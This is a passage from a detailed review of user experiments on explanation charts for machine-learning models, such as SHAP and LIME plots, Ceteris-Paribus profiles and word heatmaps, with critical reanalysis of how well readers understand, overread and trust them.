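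Some of that drop comes from how Collaris and colleagues wrote the questions. One sign question had two correct answers, and participants had to select both. The question about a minimal set offered all twelve features, and many people seem to have missed the word "minimal". Checking the answers by hand, they found that 52% would have been right without that requirement. Hardly anyone correctly answered the sign question about what happens if a feature increases. If about 9% did, the other three sign questions averaged roughly 55% with bars. Leaving out the two worst questions did not change the comparison between charts, but the problems with the questions make 44% a poor estimate of how many people can tell a positive bar from a negative one.

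Bars and waterfall plots tied on basic questions, which is mildly surprising because people judge lengths less accurately when bars start at different points, as they do in a waterfall plot. One likely reason is that a waterfall plot lists its features in order of size, so the reader can find the top three without judging any lengths. With a force plot, the reader has to compare lengths on both sides of the prediction to find the third most important feature overall. People also took longer to answer basic questions with the force plot, which fits this explanation, though the experiment did not test it.

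Accuracy varied at least as much between participants as between charts. With a bar chart, a participant one standard deviation above the middle would get about 71% of the additivity questions right, and one equally far below would get about 27%.

### Seeing a chart second

Practice helped on basic questions with bars, where the typical score was about 82% when the bars came first and 92% when they came second. On sign and additivity questions, people who saw the bars second did no better than people who saw them first.

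The waterfall plot did as well as the bars when people saw it first, and slightly better on sign and additivity questions when they saw it second. The regression terms for both gains were statistically significant. The force plot's disadvantage appeared mainly among people who saw it first. Those who saw it second had already worked through a bar chart or a waterfall plot of another house, and Collaris and colleagues suspect that this helped.

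The waterfall plot's advantage over bars may therefore depend on experience. The experiment found no clear difference among people who had seen neither chart, but a small advantage for the waterfall plot after a few minutes of practice. A loan officer who looks at such charts every week is closer to the participants after practice, although two charts per person is very little practice. The participants had also practised the quiz, since its questions followed the same templates both times, and the experiment cannot separate that from learning to read the charts.

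### "What happens to the predicted house price?"

Participants had to say whether the predicted price would increase, decrease or stay the same if a feature increased, or choose "You cannot tell". The last answer is correct, because a feature can have a positive bar even when increasing it lowers the price, as with the example house's distance. But 91% answered that the price would rise or fall, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

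It is hard to know how much of this the charts caused, because no group answered the question without a chart to show how many people would have picked a direction anyway. Collaris and colleagues think many people used common sense and assumed that a house is worth less if crime goes up. Relying on common sense is also a problem, because readers then mistake their own beliefs about neighbourhoods for facts about the model, and nothing in the three charts would correct them.

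Earlier, *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (2021) found that people who saw Shapley explanations wrongly thought they knew enough to get the outcome they wanted by changing a feature. If the bars had shown the slopes of a linear surrogate fitted close to the house, "increase" or "decrease" could have been correct answers.

### New designs and readers who know AI

Collaris and colleagues wondered whether some of SHAP's design choices had made the newer charts less effective. They found the direction of the waterfall and force plots counterintuitive, and noted that using red for positive and blue for negative reverses a common colour scheme.

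A follow-up experiment tested a waterfall plot that runs from top to bottom and a force plot with the positive features on the right. The analysis covered 279 of the 300 additional people recruited. Their scores were similar to those for the old designs, with no notable improvement in correct answers.

However, comparing the designs means comparing two separately recruited groups that were not quite alike. The second group did worse on basic questions with the bar chart, even though the chart had not changed. The coefficient for this difference was −0.46, equivalent to a drop from the first group's 87% to about 81%. The force plot score stayed near 77% because an estimate of +0.49 offset the drop. The gap between the two charts on basic questions would then shrink from about ten points to four.

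The +0.49 was not statistically significant, so it may be noise. The new layout may also have fixed part of the problem, or the first experiment may have overestimated it. The follow-up gives weaker support than the first experiment for the paper's conclusion that the force plot was "consistently worse".

Collaris and colleagues had also expected readers with more expertise to benefit more from the elaborate charts. They asked participants how familiar they were with data graphics, how much they knew about AI, and how much they enjoyed difficult thinking (which the paper calls cognitive skills). None of these made much difference to which chart worked best. People who enjoyed difficult thinking did somewhat better on additivity questions with bars, but that advantage disappeared with waterfall plots.

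When Collaris and colleagues combined the two samples (546 people), those who reported knowing more about AI scored slightly lower. The effect was tiny, about a fifth of a question out of nine for each unit on the study's scale. These people also found the charts more informative, so they may have felt surer than they should have. Some of them may instead have noticed that the additivity questions don't always match how a model with interactions behaves. The study has no data that would settle this.

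Collaris and colleagues overstate their findings when they conclude that their advice applies to people with any level of visual literacy, thinking skills or experience with AI. All their participants had degrees, and they rated their own abilities instead of taking a test. In Kandel and colleagues' experiments on health risks, people with low and high literacy got different results from the same charts.

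### Are bars the best choice?

The case for bars is that they are simpler than waterfall plots and did about as well, but the lack of a significant difference does not show that the two charts are equally good. On additivity questions, the typical score was seven points higher with the waterfall plot, and the published regression does not test that gap directly. One coefficient compares the charts on basic questions, and another tests whether the waterfall plot's advantage is larger on additivity questions than on basic ones. Neither was significant. Finding out which chart is better for adding up attributions would require comparing them on additivity questions alone.

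Collaris and colleagues also analysed data from only 267 people, slightly fewer than the 288 or so they calculated they needed to detect a medium-sized difference between charts. A smaller difference could still matter to a bank or hospital that uses thousands of these charts.

The experiment also did not show that bars are simpler in practice. Participants took about as long with waterfall plots as with bars, and their ratings of how informative the two were did not differ significantly. Collaris and colleagues suggest that the extra mental effort of reading a waterfall plot might cancel out the benefit of its extra information. That is plausible, but they did not measure mental effort, so the preference for bars rests on the general principle of using the plainer of two charts that do equally well.

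The evidence against the force plot is better. In the first experiment, the force plot lowered the share of correct answers by about 6 percentage points compared with bars, or roughly half a question out of nine, and people rated it less informative. Collaris and colleagues estimate that about a quarter of this drop occurred because people found the chart less informative. But participants rated the chart after the quiz, so struggling with the questions could instead have lowered their ratings.

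Collaris and colleagues point out another problem with blaming the force plot's design. The force plot also differs in layout, because it arranges the features along a horizontal strip while the other two charts list them from top to bottom. People may find a list easier to read. The follow-up did not test this, because the new force plot was still a horizontal strip. The cause matters little to someone choosing between the standard charts, but it matters to anyone designing a new one.

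These results come from one data set, one model and two houses. House prices are familiar, and the attributions were in the same unit as the prediction, whereas many SHAP charts explain a classification in log-odds. Few people outside statistics use that scale, and additivity is harder to understand on it. Collaris and colleagues expect their results to hold for classification but say they can't be sure.

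Bars seem a sensible default for newcomers who want to know which features matter most, and force plots seem a poor first chart. The waterfall plot is still a reasonable choice for readers who need to see how the features' contributions add up to a prediction. Collaris and colleagues also suggest a hybrid that shows simple bars and adds cues about additivity when the reader wants them, but they have not tested it.

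### Classifying cases with old and new charts

Two much smaller studies from Rio de Janeiro gave people a harder task than reading a chart. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Visual Representations of SHAP Values*, Cunha and Barbosa (2024) asked people to classify cases with and without SHAP's standard charts. Cunha's master's dissertation, *Producing and Evaluating Visual Representations Toward Effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025), appears to describe the same experiment in more detail, and it adds a second one that used newly designed charts.

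The first experiment used medical records of women tested for diabetes. To stop participants from relying on what they knew about the disease, the questionnaire described the patients as extraterrestrials with an unknown illness and labelled the features "Symptom 1", "Symptom 2" and so on. This avoids the common-sense problem in the Boston quiz. The eleven valid respondents all had a mathematical or statistical background and at least intermediate knowledge of machine learning. Each used one type of chart: bars, a waterfall plot or a beeswarm plot.

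The respondents first studied four solved examples and classified four cases without any explanation. They then did the same with a chart, and finally with a chart and a written description of how to read it. Cunha reports that they got 50% right without an explanation, 59% with a chart, and 9% with a chart and text. (The dissertation's case-by-case figures imply 64% for the first step, in which case the charts did not help at all.)

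The drop to 9% is probably weak evidence about the text. That step came last, when people were tired, and two of its four cases were ones that nobody got right. The task was also unclear. Some respondents said they didn't know whether to give the true diagnosis or the model's answer, and these were opposites in two of the four cases in every set, because the model was wrong about them.

Respondents scored highest with bars (40.6%), then the beeswarm plot (37.5%) and the waterfall plot (25%), but none of the differences was statistically significant. Each group had only four people, and the percentages work out to 13 correct answers out of 32 for bars and 8 out of 32 for the waterfall plot. Respondents felt most confident with the waterfall plot, despite scoring lowest with it. That mismatch would be worrying in a larger study, but in groups this small one or two unusual people could produce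 it.

Cunha concluded that visualization specialists should help design the charts. For the second experiment, three visualization researchers each sketched ideas and then agreed on four charts. The first was still a bar chart of the attributions. The second used histograms to show whether each feature value is common or rare, and the third used the same histograms but also showed where the model tends to be right or wrong. The fourth was a grid showing how a feature's attribution varies with its value.

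This time Cunha used loan applications and clearly asked for the model's answer in the questionnaire. To keep the cases similarly difficult, Cunha chose only those the model answered with very high confidence. The fifteen respondents gave 14 correct answers out of 60 (23.3%) without the charts and 17 out of 60 (28.3%) with them.

Both scores are strangely low, since guessing between the two possible answers would give about 30 out of 60. Cunha takes the results as a sign that predicting a model is very hard, but difficulty alone should lower scores only to 50%. Something, perhaps the choice of cases, must have misled people. Half of the cases were again errors by the model, deliberately chosen from those it made with high confidence. The experiment therefore can't show much about whether the new charts help.

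Between 53% and 60% of respondents still preferred the new set to SHAP's own charts on each of five qualities, including understandability and trustworthiness, while between 20% and 29% preferred SHAP's. But three of the fifteen respondents were the researchers who had designed the new set. If all three chose their own work, only five or six of the other twelve did too. The new set also contained information that SHAP's charts lack, such as how common each value is, so these preferences don't only reflect how the attributions were drawn.

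### Which outcome the bars point towards

Even with the chart type fixed, the designer has to choose which outcome counts as positive. Suppose a model gives the average loan applicant a 60% chance of approval. For one applicant, income adds 5 points and debts subtract 25, so the chance is 40%. The chart could instead show the chance of rejection, which would start at 40%, fall 5 points for income, rise 25 for debts, and end at 60%. The information is the same, but every bar changes direction, and the longest positive bar is now debts, the factor that most hurt the applicant's chance of approval.

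Hadash, Willemsen and colleagues (2022), in *Improving understandability of feature contributions in model-agnostic explainable AI tools*, compared these two ways of framing an explanation. Participants rated explanations of loan decisions and music recommendations as easier to understand when the numbers referred to the outcome the user would see as good, such as getting the loan. This held even when the model predicted the bad outcome. A rejected applicant should therefore see how each feature affected the chance of approval.

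Hadash and colleagues also tried adding a label saying what each bar means, such as "this feature leads to +5% eligibility". With these labels, the chart's framing no longer made a difference, although labels about the good outcome worked better than labels about the bad one. The labels probably help because, without them, a reader who sees a negative bar in a chart about rejection has to work out that a lower chance of rejection means a higher chance of a loan. Hadash and colleagues built both ideas into a software package called ArgueView.

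These changes are easy to make, and they address signs, which gave participants in the Boston quiz a lot of trouble. But Hadash and colleagues measured how understandable people found the explanations, which may not show how well they read them, since Cunha's respondents preferred charts that barely improved their answers. A label could also make one mistake more likely. An applicant may take "leads to +5% eligibility" to mean that more of the same feature would raise the chance further, an inference that 91% of people made about house prices without any such label.

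## Experiments comparing explanation tools: understanding, overreading and trust

People who choose an explanation tool usually choose its content and its drawing together. A LIME panel and a graph of how the price changes with distance differ in both information and appearance, so when readers do better with one of them, it is hard to tell which difference helped. Experiments that compare whole tools are still useful because they cover things that a quiz on one set of attributions misses, such as what readers wrongly conclude and how much they trust the model afterwards.

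### What the inventors of LIME and SHAP tested

Ribeiro and colleagues took the newsgroup classifier that relied on words such as "Posting" to separate Christianity from atheism and trained a second version on data with many of these words removed. The original scored higher on held-out newsgroup posts (94.0% against 88.6%) but lower on a new set of web pages about religion (57.3% against 69.0%), so choosing by the usual held-out score would have favored the version that generalized worse.

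People recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, then saw both classifiers' explanations side by side. They knew something about religion but were not machine learning experts. After seeing six posts with six words highlighted in each, they chose the classifier they expected to work better in the real world. They were good at this, and LIME helped them more than a cruder method that deletes influential words until the prediction changes.

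Another test used a classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. The 27 participants were graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Before they saw any explanations, 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue and 10 trusted the classifier. Afterwards, 25 mentioned snow and 3 trusted it.

These results are useful for anyone debugging a model, but they don't show that people read the charts correctly. A person only has to notice the word "Posting" to reject a classifier that relies on it. The length and direction of its bar hardly matter, so a plain list of the six words might have worked just as well. Ribeiro and colleagues did not test such a list.

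Lundberg and Lee tested whether SHAP divides credit the way people do, and reported that its values agreed with human intuition better than those of several existing methods. This tests the formula rather than how well people read its results. In the garden and garage example, someone who gives each feature half of the 8 agrees with SHAP, but could still look at a bar of 4 and conclude that a garage alone adds 4 to the price, when in that model it adds nothing.

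### Six explanations of an unfair model

*Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, by Zhanna Kaufman and three colleagues, reports a much larger comparison. They collected 26 visualizations from 20 tools and sorted them on 27 yes-or-no design dimensions, such as whether colour shows the direction of a feature's effect, whether the chart gives a base value, and whether it groups feature values into bins. They then chose six visualizations that covered most of the designs: LIME's panel, SHAP's waterfall and force plots, and three that work differently.

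- ELI5 prints the contributions in a table, with large positive ones in green at the top and large negative ones in red at the bottom.
- Ceteris-Paribus profiles ("other things being equal") have one graph per feature, showing how the prediction would change if only that feature changed. For the example house, the distance graph would climb until 5 km and then fall, with a mark at 7 km.
- Anchors gives a rule that is enough to fix the prediction almost every time, such as "between 5 and 7 km out, with 5 rooms: price above 30". It adds examples that satisfy or break the rule.

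The model recommended whether to give people loans, using their age, education, occupation, working hours and sex. It strongly favored men, approving 24% of the men and 1.4% of the women in a test set. Each participant saw seven scenarios. Three showed a man, three showed a woman, and one showed a man and a woman who differed only in sex but got different recommendations.

The comparison had 438 participants from Prolific, or about 73 for each visualization, and another 380 took part in follow-ups. About three quarters of the 818 said they were beginners in machine learning or knew nothing about it, and 22 called themselves experts.

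Kaufman and colleagues used the same feature ranking and contributions, normally SHAP's, for every tool. The "LIME" group therefore saw SHAP's numbers in LIME's layout, so its results are evidence about the layout, not about whether LIME's own weights are easier to understand.

For every applicant, participants answered three questions: whether the model would approve the loan, which feature had the most predictive power for the decision, and which factors pushed the model towards "yes" or "no". The comprehension score is the total number of correct answers. LIME's panel scored highest (41.2), followed by the waterfall plot (39.7), the force plot (38.7) and ELI5's table (36.3). Ceteris-Paribus profiles (23.9) and Anchors (23.0) scored much lower. The paper gives no maximum score, so the scores can only be used to compare the tools.

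About two thirds of the LIME group's points came from the question about which factors pushed which way, so the total largely measures how well participants told positive contributions from negative ones. LIME's small lead may also have little to do with its bars, because its panel includes a separate chart of the probability of each outcome and a table of the applicant's details, and participants singled out both as helpful. The force plot's total was only one point below the waterfall plot's, a smaller gap than the house price quiz might suggest.

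The gap of about 15 points between the top four and the bottom two is much more striking, but the questions contributed a lot to it. Ceteris-Paribus profiles aren't designed to rank features, so to find the most important one, participants had to judge how much each graph moved up and down, a technique they had just learned in a tutorial. Kaufman and colleagues acknowledge this and say they could not ask questions better suited to the profiles because the answers were not in the LIME, SHAP or ELI5 charts. For example, a reader could use the profile for working hours to look up whether an applicant would get the loan by working ten more hours a week, but even an ideal reader could not tell from the other charts.

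One of the follow-ups supports this view. Kaufman and colleagues added the prediction and each feature's contribution to the profiles, as numbers that appeared when the reader moved the mouse over a graph. Comprehension rose by 0.68 standard deviations, a fairly large effect. The graphs themselves had not changed, so the original profiles seem to have scored badly mainly because they lacked the numbers the quiz asked for. (The comparison group was the one from the main study, whose answers the researchers reused.)

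Participants also wrote about what had helped them understand the model. Colour was the favourite, with 186 people naming it as most helpful and 31 as least helpful. Only 16 named the base value as most helpful, while 52 named it as least helpful. This is a problem for SHAP, because its attributions have no meaning without a base value. But none of the three quiz questions required the base value, so participants may have been reporting only what they needed to answer them.

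Participants' ratings of their own understanding would have been a poor substitute for the quiz. Their correlation with quiz scores was only 0.33, so they account for about 11% of the variation in scores.

### Curves, bars and the effort of reading them

*COGAM* (Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues, 2020) had already included the kind of "what if" question missing from the loan study. It used generalized additive models, which add up a separate curve for each feature. The example house's price formula is one of these, since it adds a curve for distance, $10d - d^2$, to a straight line for rooms, $3r$.

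The full model needs one graph per feature, which is a lot to look at when there are twelve. A sparse linear model is shorter because it keeps only some features and gives each a single weight. Abdul and colleagues drew these weights as lollipops, dots on sticks whose distance from zero shows the size of the weight. Unlike a SHAP bar, a lollipop shows a coefficient, so a reader can multiply it by a change in the feature to find how much the linear model's prediction changes. As a compromise, COGAM draws curves for some features and lollipops for others.

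To decide how many curves to keep, they needed a measure of reading effort. They proposed counting "visual chunks", the stretches of a curve between its turning points. The curve for distance turns once, at 5 km, so it has two chunks. The total effort is then

$$CL \propto N_{\text{chunks}} + \alpha N_{\text{lines}} + \beta N_{\text{lollipops}}$$

where $N_{\text{lines}}$ is the number of graphs that show a straight line. To estimate the weights, they timed 305 people who each studied and tried to memorize one of 27 charts. By their regression, a straight-line graph takes as much effort as about 1.8 chunks of a curve, and a lollipop as much as about 1.2. (The paper's own value for $\beta$, 0.686, appears to compare a lollipop with a straight-line graph instead.) Drawing the house model as two graphs would cost 2 + 1.8 = 3.8, and replacing the line for rooms with a lollipop would bring this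 down to 3.2.

The evidence for counting chunks is weak. The regression explained about a third of the variation in reading time (on a log scale), and the number of curved graphs was the main thing that slowed people down. With that number held fixed, extra chunks went with slightly shorter reading times, the opposite of what the theory predicts. Most of the charts had a similar number of chunks per curve, so the experiment was poorly suited to separating the effect of chunks from the effect of curves. The formula also has no term for where a bar starts, so it can't be used to choose between a bar chart and a waterfall plot.

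The main experiment used Boston house prices to compare lollipops, the COGAM mixture and a full set of curves. People took longest to study the curves and drew them least accurately from memory. The researchers then showed the charts again and asked how much the price would change if a feature went from one value to another. This time the order of accuracy reversed, and people made the smallest errors with curves and the largest with lollipops.

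Several participants disliked the arithmetic. One complained that the multipliers "relied on me doing a large portion of the math", and another found negative weights confusing because an "increase" then lowered the price. A curve shows the trend directly. But some of the difference may come from content, because the linear model also described house prices less accurately.

Only 398 of the 1,858 people who attempted this survey passed its chart-reading test, which required a score of 80%. The results therefore describe unusually capable chart readers, some of whom still had trouble with weights and multiplication. Abdul and colleagues took the low pass rate as a sign that most lay users are not ready to interpret such explanations.

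Graphs of this type ranked near the bottom in the loan study but at the top in this one. The most likely reason is that participants in the loan study were asked what had contributed to a prediction, while Abdul and colleagues asked theirs what would change it. An organization that expects its readers to ask both questions probably needs both kinds of chart.

### Conclusions the explanation does not support

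A reader who gets every question about a chart right may still believe things the chart doesn't show. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2024) tested for this by asking 200 people in the United Kingdom some questions that the explanations answered and some that they didn't.

The models being explained predicted the risk of a chronic disease from measurements such as glucose and body mass index (BMI). Half the participants had a decision tree and half had a logistic regression. Both models are simple enough that the researchers could make every explanation exactly right, so participants' mistakes can't have been caused by a surrogate that fits badly.

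Everyone saw four explanations: a bar chart of feature importance, a map of how the prediction varies with two features, a sentence giving the smallest change that would reverse the prediction, and the model itself. The bar chart ranked the features for the model as a whole and did not show whether each one raised or lowered the prediction, so it was closer to a chart of average absolute SHAP values than to a SHAP or LIME chart for one case.

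For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or "cannot infer from the explanation". They could settle only one of the two by looking at the explanation. With the importance bars, for example, they could check whether the model uses all seven measurements and whether glucose matters most, but not whether a higher BMI and more insulin would raise the predicted risk, because the bars don't show the direction of an effect.

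| Explanation | Correct on what it states | Correct on what it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Map of two features | 85% | about 24% |
| Feature importance bars | 68% | about 20% |
| Smallest change that reverses the prediction | 53% | 39% |
| The model itself | 50% | about 27% |

The approximate figures are calculated from the published regression. Guessing at random among three answers would be right 33% of the time. Readers of the importance bars did worse than that on the open question, so most of them must have believed that the bars, or something they already knew, answered it. Most people made a similar mistake in the house price quiz.

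With the importance bars, participants who wrongly answered "true" or "false" to the question the bars left open were also more confident than those who correctly chose "cannot infer". On questions about what the bars do state, participants who answered correctly were more confident. On average, participants were about as confident about what the importance bars left open as about what they stated. With the other three explanations, they were at least somewhat less confident about the open questions. Designers therefore can't count on readers to notice when they have read more into an importance chart than it states.

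Xuan and colleagues conclude that explanations which are easier to understand are also easier to misread. The table is consistent with this, but it has only four rows. Individual participants did not show the same trade-off. Those who did well on the information an explanation stated did no worse on the information it left out, and people with more education did better on both. The trade-off seems to depend on the kind of explanation, and nothing in the data suggests that teaching people to read a chart would make them misread it more.

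Participants may have made some of the errors because they were reluctant to answer "cannot infer". It was correct for four of the eight statements, but they chose it less than twice on average. People taking a quiz may assume that every question has a definite answer. This reluctance can't explain all the errors, because participants correctly chose "cannot infer" much more often for the sentence about reversing the prediction than for the importance bars. But they also found that sentence harder to understand, and some may have chosen "cannot infer" because they were confused.

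As a remedy, Xuan and colleagues suggest combining explanations that cover each other's gaps, though they did not test the idea. For a bar chart explaining a house price, this would mean adding a graph of price against distance for readers who want to know how moving farther out would change the price. They doubt that warnings alone would be enough, since no list could include everything an explanation leaves open.

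### Better understanding, lower trust

Participants in the loan study also rated the model itself. To measure perceived bias, Kaufman and colleagues asked whether the model included potentially discriminating factors, whether it used the right features, and whether it was fair. To measure trust, they asked how far participants trusted the model to decide on their own loans and other people's, whether it was accurate, whether they trusted its data, and whether they trusted computer models in general.

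| Visualization | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP force plot | 15.0 | 45.8 |
| LIME panel | 14.2 | 50.2 |
| ELI5 table | 13.9 | 51.4 |
| SHAP waterfall plot | 12.6 | 52.0 |
| Anchors | 11.9 | 53.9 |
| Ceteris-Paribus profiles | 10.5 | 58.3 |

Ranking the visualizations by how much bias people saw in the model gives exactly the reverse of ranking them by how much people trusted it. People who understood the model better also trusted it less (correlation −0.28), which is sensible because the model hardly ever approved a woman.

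A mediation analysis estimates how much of a relationship runs through a third variable. Here, each extra point of comprehension went with 0.27 more points of perceived bias, and each point of perceived bias went with 2.35 fewer points of trust. Multiplying the two gives the indirect effect:

$$0.27 \times (-2.35) \approx -0.63$$

The direct effect of comprehension on trust, with perceived bias held fixed, was +0.05 and not statistically significant. Understanding the model therefore lowered trust only to the extent that people also saw the model as more biased. The LIME group scored 17.3 points higher on comprehension than the group with Ceteris-Paribus profiles. For a gap of that size, the estimates predict about 10 points less trust in the LIME group, and the actual difference was 8 points.

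These are still correlations among answers from the same people. Someone who already distrusts algorithms might study the charts more suspiciously and find more bias. The two scales also overlap, since a person who has just called a model unfair is unlikely to say they trust it much. Kaufman and colleagues therefore ran three experiments, changing one thing and measuring the results in standard deviations.

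| Change | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers added to Ceteris-Paribus profiles | +0.68 | +0.22 | −0.26 |
| Fairer model, same chart | −0.16 | −0.33 | +0.44 |
| Extra graphs instead of a simpler chart, same unfair model | −0.07 | −0.27 | +0.20 |

The second and third experiments used a new chart that combined LIME's probabilities and table with a bar like the one in SHAP's force plot. To make the fairer model, the researchers required similar approval rates for men and women and for older and younger people, which lowered accuracy only from 81.4% to 79.0%. Participants appropriately trusted the fairer model more.

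The third experiment is more worrying. One version of the chart added Ceteris-Paribus graphs that appeared under the mouse, and the other removed the axes to make the chart simpler. People who got the extra graphs saw less bias and trusted the model more, although it was just as unfair. Kaufman and colleagues warn that designs can hide bias in this way. The added graphs were accurate, so a company could hide bias without showing anyone a false number. Because the versions differed in both the graphs and the axes, it is unclear which change was responsible.

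The smaller effects in the table also look less certain than the paper suggests. Each group had about 75 people. If the figures compare one total per person, a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between groups of this size would turn up by chance roughly one time in five. Yet the paper reports odds of less than one in a thousand for most of these effects, possibly because the tests counted each person's answers to the seven scenarios separately, which would overstate the evidence. The gain in comprehension from adding numbers and the gain in trust from a fairer model are large enough to be convincing despite this problem, but the effect on trust of redesigning the chart may not be.

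### Why more trust is not a better result

Many evaluations of explanations ask people whether they trust the model and count a higher rating as a success. In the loan study, Ceteris-Paribus profiles and Anchors would have come out best by this measure, but their readers did worst on the comprehension questions. Ribeiro and colleagues instead counted a drop in trust as a success in their test with wolves and huskies. Both measures depend on knowing how good the model is.

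Trust also depends on things unrelated to the explanation. Kaufman and colleagues asked participants whether the model would probably give them a loan and, if not, whether that would be the right decision. Trust was 1.26 standard deviations higher among people who expected a loan or agreed with being refused one, a difference nearly five times the largest effect of any chart design. Part of this is circular, because agreeing with a refusal is a way of trusting the model. Still, even a perfectly readable chart could get poor trust ratings from people who expect to be refused and think the refusal would be wrong.

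A more useful test would be whether an explanation makes people trust a good model more than a bad one. The experiment with the fairer model ran this test and found a difference of 0.44 standard deviations, but used only one chart. Repeating it with bars, a waterfall plot and a force plot would show which best helps people tell the two models apart.

Even then, some readers would react to the list of features without reading the attributions. Some participants considered the fairer model discriminatory simply because its inputs included sex and age, and all 19 non-binary participants in the study judged whichever model they saw to be discriminatory. People can reasonably object to a bank using sex at all, even if its bar on the chart is short. A low trust rating may therefore reflect a correct reading of the chart, a misreading of it, or a view about lending that doesn't depend on the chart.

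## Experiments on word heatmaps and image saliency maps

A heatmap lays its colours over the text or image it explains, so readers see the attributions in context, but the text or image can also affect how they read the colours. If "unforgettable" and "bad" have the same shade of red in a restaurant review, the longer word has more than four times as much red, whereas a bar chart would give both words bars of equal length.

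### "How important was this word to the model?"

In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) tested whether such differences matter. They showed 50 people on Mechanical Turk 150 short sentences from online reviews, with every word in some shade of red. Participants believed the shades came from a model that judges whether a sentence is positive or negative. They rated how important one word in each sentence was to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7.

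A program picked the shades at random, separately for each participant. Real attributions tend to be larger for words like "horrible", which would make it hard to separate the effect of the colour from the effect of the word. With random shades, two words with the same shade should get the same rating on average, so any difference between their average ratings comes from the readers.

The researchers modelled each rating as the result of a hidden score:

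$$\eta = f_1(\text{shade}) + f_2(\text{word length}) + f_3(\text{sentence length}) + \dots + \text{rater}$$

Each $f$ is a curve fitted to the data, and the last term allows for people who rate everything high or low. Six cut points, running from −1 to 9.22, divide the hidden score into the seven possible ratings. They are about 2 units apart, so a change of about 2 units in the hidden score moves a rating by one point.

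They then ran two more experiments. One had 25 German speakers, who believed the model was checking facts. The other had 60 English speakers and used real attributions, computed with Integrated Gradients for a sentiment model. Shade had a strong effect in all three experiments, as it should, but so did some factors unrelated to the attribution.

| Property | Effect on the rating | Where it was significant |
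|---|---|---|
| Word length | Higher for longer words, up to about 8 characters in English and 15 in German | All three experiments |
| Sentence length | Lower in longer sentences | English and German, random shades |
| Place in the series of 150 sentences | Higher later on | English and German, random shades |
| Rank of the shade in its sentence | Lower if other words were darker | English, random shades and real attributions |
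| Sentiment of the word | Higher for strongly positive or negative words | English, random shades |
| Capital letters | Higher, especially for words entirely in capitals | German |

Word frequency mattered only with the real attributions, and a word's position and grammatical role mattered only in German.

Most of these effects were small. In Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues' plots for the first experiment, moving from the palest to the darkest shade raises the hidden score by more than 10 units, or about five rating points. The curves for the other properties stay within about 0.8 units, or 0.4 of a rating point. The German plots cover a wider range, up to about 2.5 units for word length, including the margins of error. German words entirely in capitals scored 1.9 units higher than lower-case ones, or roughly one rating point, but that estimate is very imprecise.

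Word length is therefore unlikely to make a reader mistake a pale word for a dark one. The distortion matters more when two words have similar shades and the reader wants to know which counted more.

Some of these effects may not be mistakes. The word length effect is the clearest mistake, since there is no good reason to think that a longer word with the same shade mattered more. But someone may reasonably rate a word as less important when the rest of the sentence is darker (the rank effect), because participants weren't told whether to judge importance on a fixed scale or relative to the other words. One participant counted four levels of red in a sentence and rated a word 3 because it seemed to be the third darkest.

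The effect of sentiment suggests that people's own opinions influenced their ratings. One participant rated a red full stop 3 because it was unclear why a full stop would be important. This is a misreading if the heatmap is right, but the random shades often made no sense, so participants had some reason to doubt them. The effect did not reappear with real attributions, perhaps because the colours were more believable or because the third experiment collected fewer ratings of ordinary heatmaps (about 3,000, compared with 7,442 in the first).

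### Correcting the colours or replacing them with bars

The third experiment also tested two remedies. Each participant saw 50 sentences as ordinary heatmaps, 50 with corrected colours, and 50 with a bar for each word.

The correction used the hidden-score model from the first experiment. For each word, a program predicted the score that readers would give its shade in this sentence, $p$, and the score they would give the same shade in a fixed reference context, $p_{\text{ref}}$. The difference is the predicted bias:

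$$b = p - p_{\text{ref}}$$

The program made a word paler if $b$ was positive and darker if $b$ was negative. It adjusted one word at a time and went through the sentence many times, because changing one word's shade also changes the ranks of the others. By the model's own estimate, this removed 95% of the bias from "Great people!" and all of it from "Horrible service."

Real readers did not respond quite as the model predicted. The correction removed the drift over the series of sentences, but it replaced the effect of word length with another that Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues considered just as distorting. It also raised ratings overall, mainly for pale words. The model had learned from other people's responses to random shades, so its predictions may not have held for new readers and real attributions.

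When every word got a bar of the same width, the effect of word length disappeared, but most of the other effects remained, including the effect of rank. The researchers were surprised that these effects remained, because each bar stood in a frame running from 0 to 1, which should have made it easier to judge a word without comparing it with its neighbours.

The ratings also rose with the attribution in much the same way for bars as for colours, which suggests that colour is good enough for a rough impression of a word's importance. This doesn't contradict Cleveland and McGill's ranking, which puts shading last, because a seven-point rating is too coarse to show whether people can tell 0.50 from 0.55.

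### "New" beside "York"

People read phrases as well as single words, so if a heatmap shades "New" dark and "York" pale, a reader may treat "New York" as one unit and overrate the importance of "York". Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, looked for this effect with the same rating question and 150 sentences from Wikipedia. They analysed responses from 64 people who saw random shades and 36 who saw SHAP values for a language model used as a fact-checker.

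Two neighbouring words counted as a phrase if they belonged together grammatically and often appeared together in Wikipedia. When the shades were random, readers rated a moderately coloured word as more important if the word to its left was dark and in the same phrase, an effect psychologists call assimilation. A dark neighbour outside the phrase made the word seem less important, which is called contrast.

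Jacovi and colleagues suggest that people look at a phrase as a whole, and so rate its words more alike, but look at unrelated words in detail and notice their differences. The results with SHAP values fit this account less well.

| Neighbour | Random shades | SHAP values |
|---|---|---|
| Left, same phrase | p = 0.038 | p = 0.49 |
| Left, different phrase | p = 0.002 | p = 0.37 |
| Right, same phrase | p = 0.578 | p = 0.01 |
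| Right, different phrase | p = 0.049 | p = 0.06 |

The second experiment found a significant effect for only one neighbour, the one that had no significant effect in the first. Its effect was assimilation for pale words and contrast for moderately coloured ones. The researchers think the results may differ because SHAP values of neighbouring words depend on each other, unlike random shades. The second experiment also had less chance of finding an effect, because most SHAP values were small and there were fewer raters. Both experiments suggest that neighbours matter, but the results don't predict which way a particular neighbour will shift a rating.

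The evidence on word length is much stronger. Jacovi and colleagues found the effect again with both kinds of shades, so it has appeared in five experiments. They also found the drift over the series with both, but not the effect of sentence length.

Explaining phrases as units, so that "New York" gets one colour, might remedy the neighbour effect, but the experiments did not test this. It would change the explanation as well as the drawing, because someone has to decide which words belong together and compute one attribution for each group.

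### A feeling of predictability

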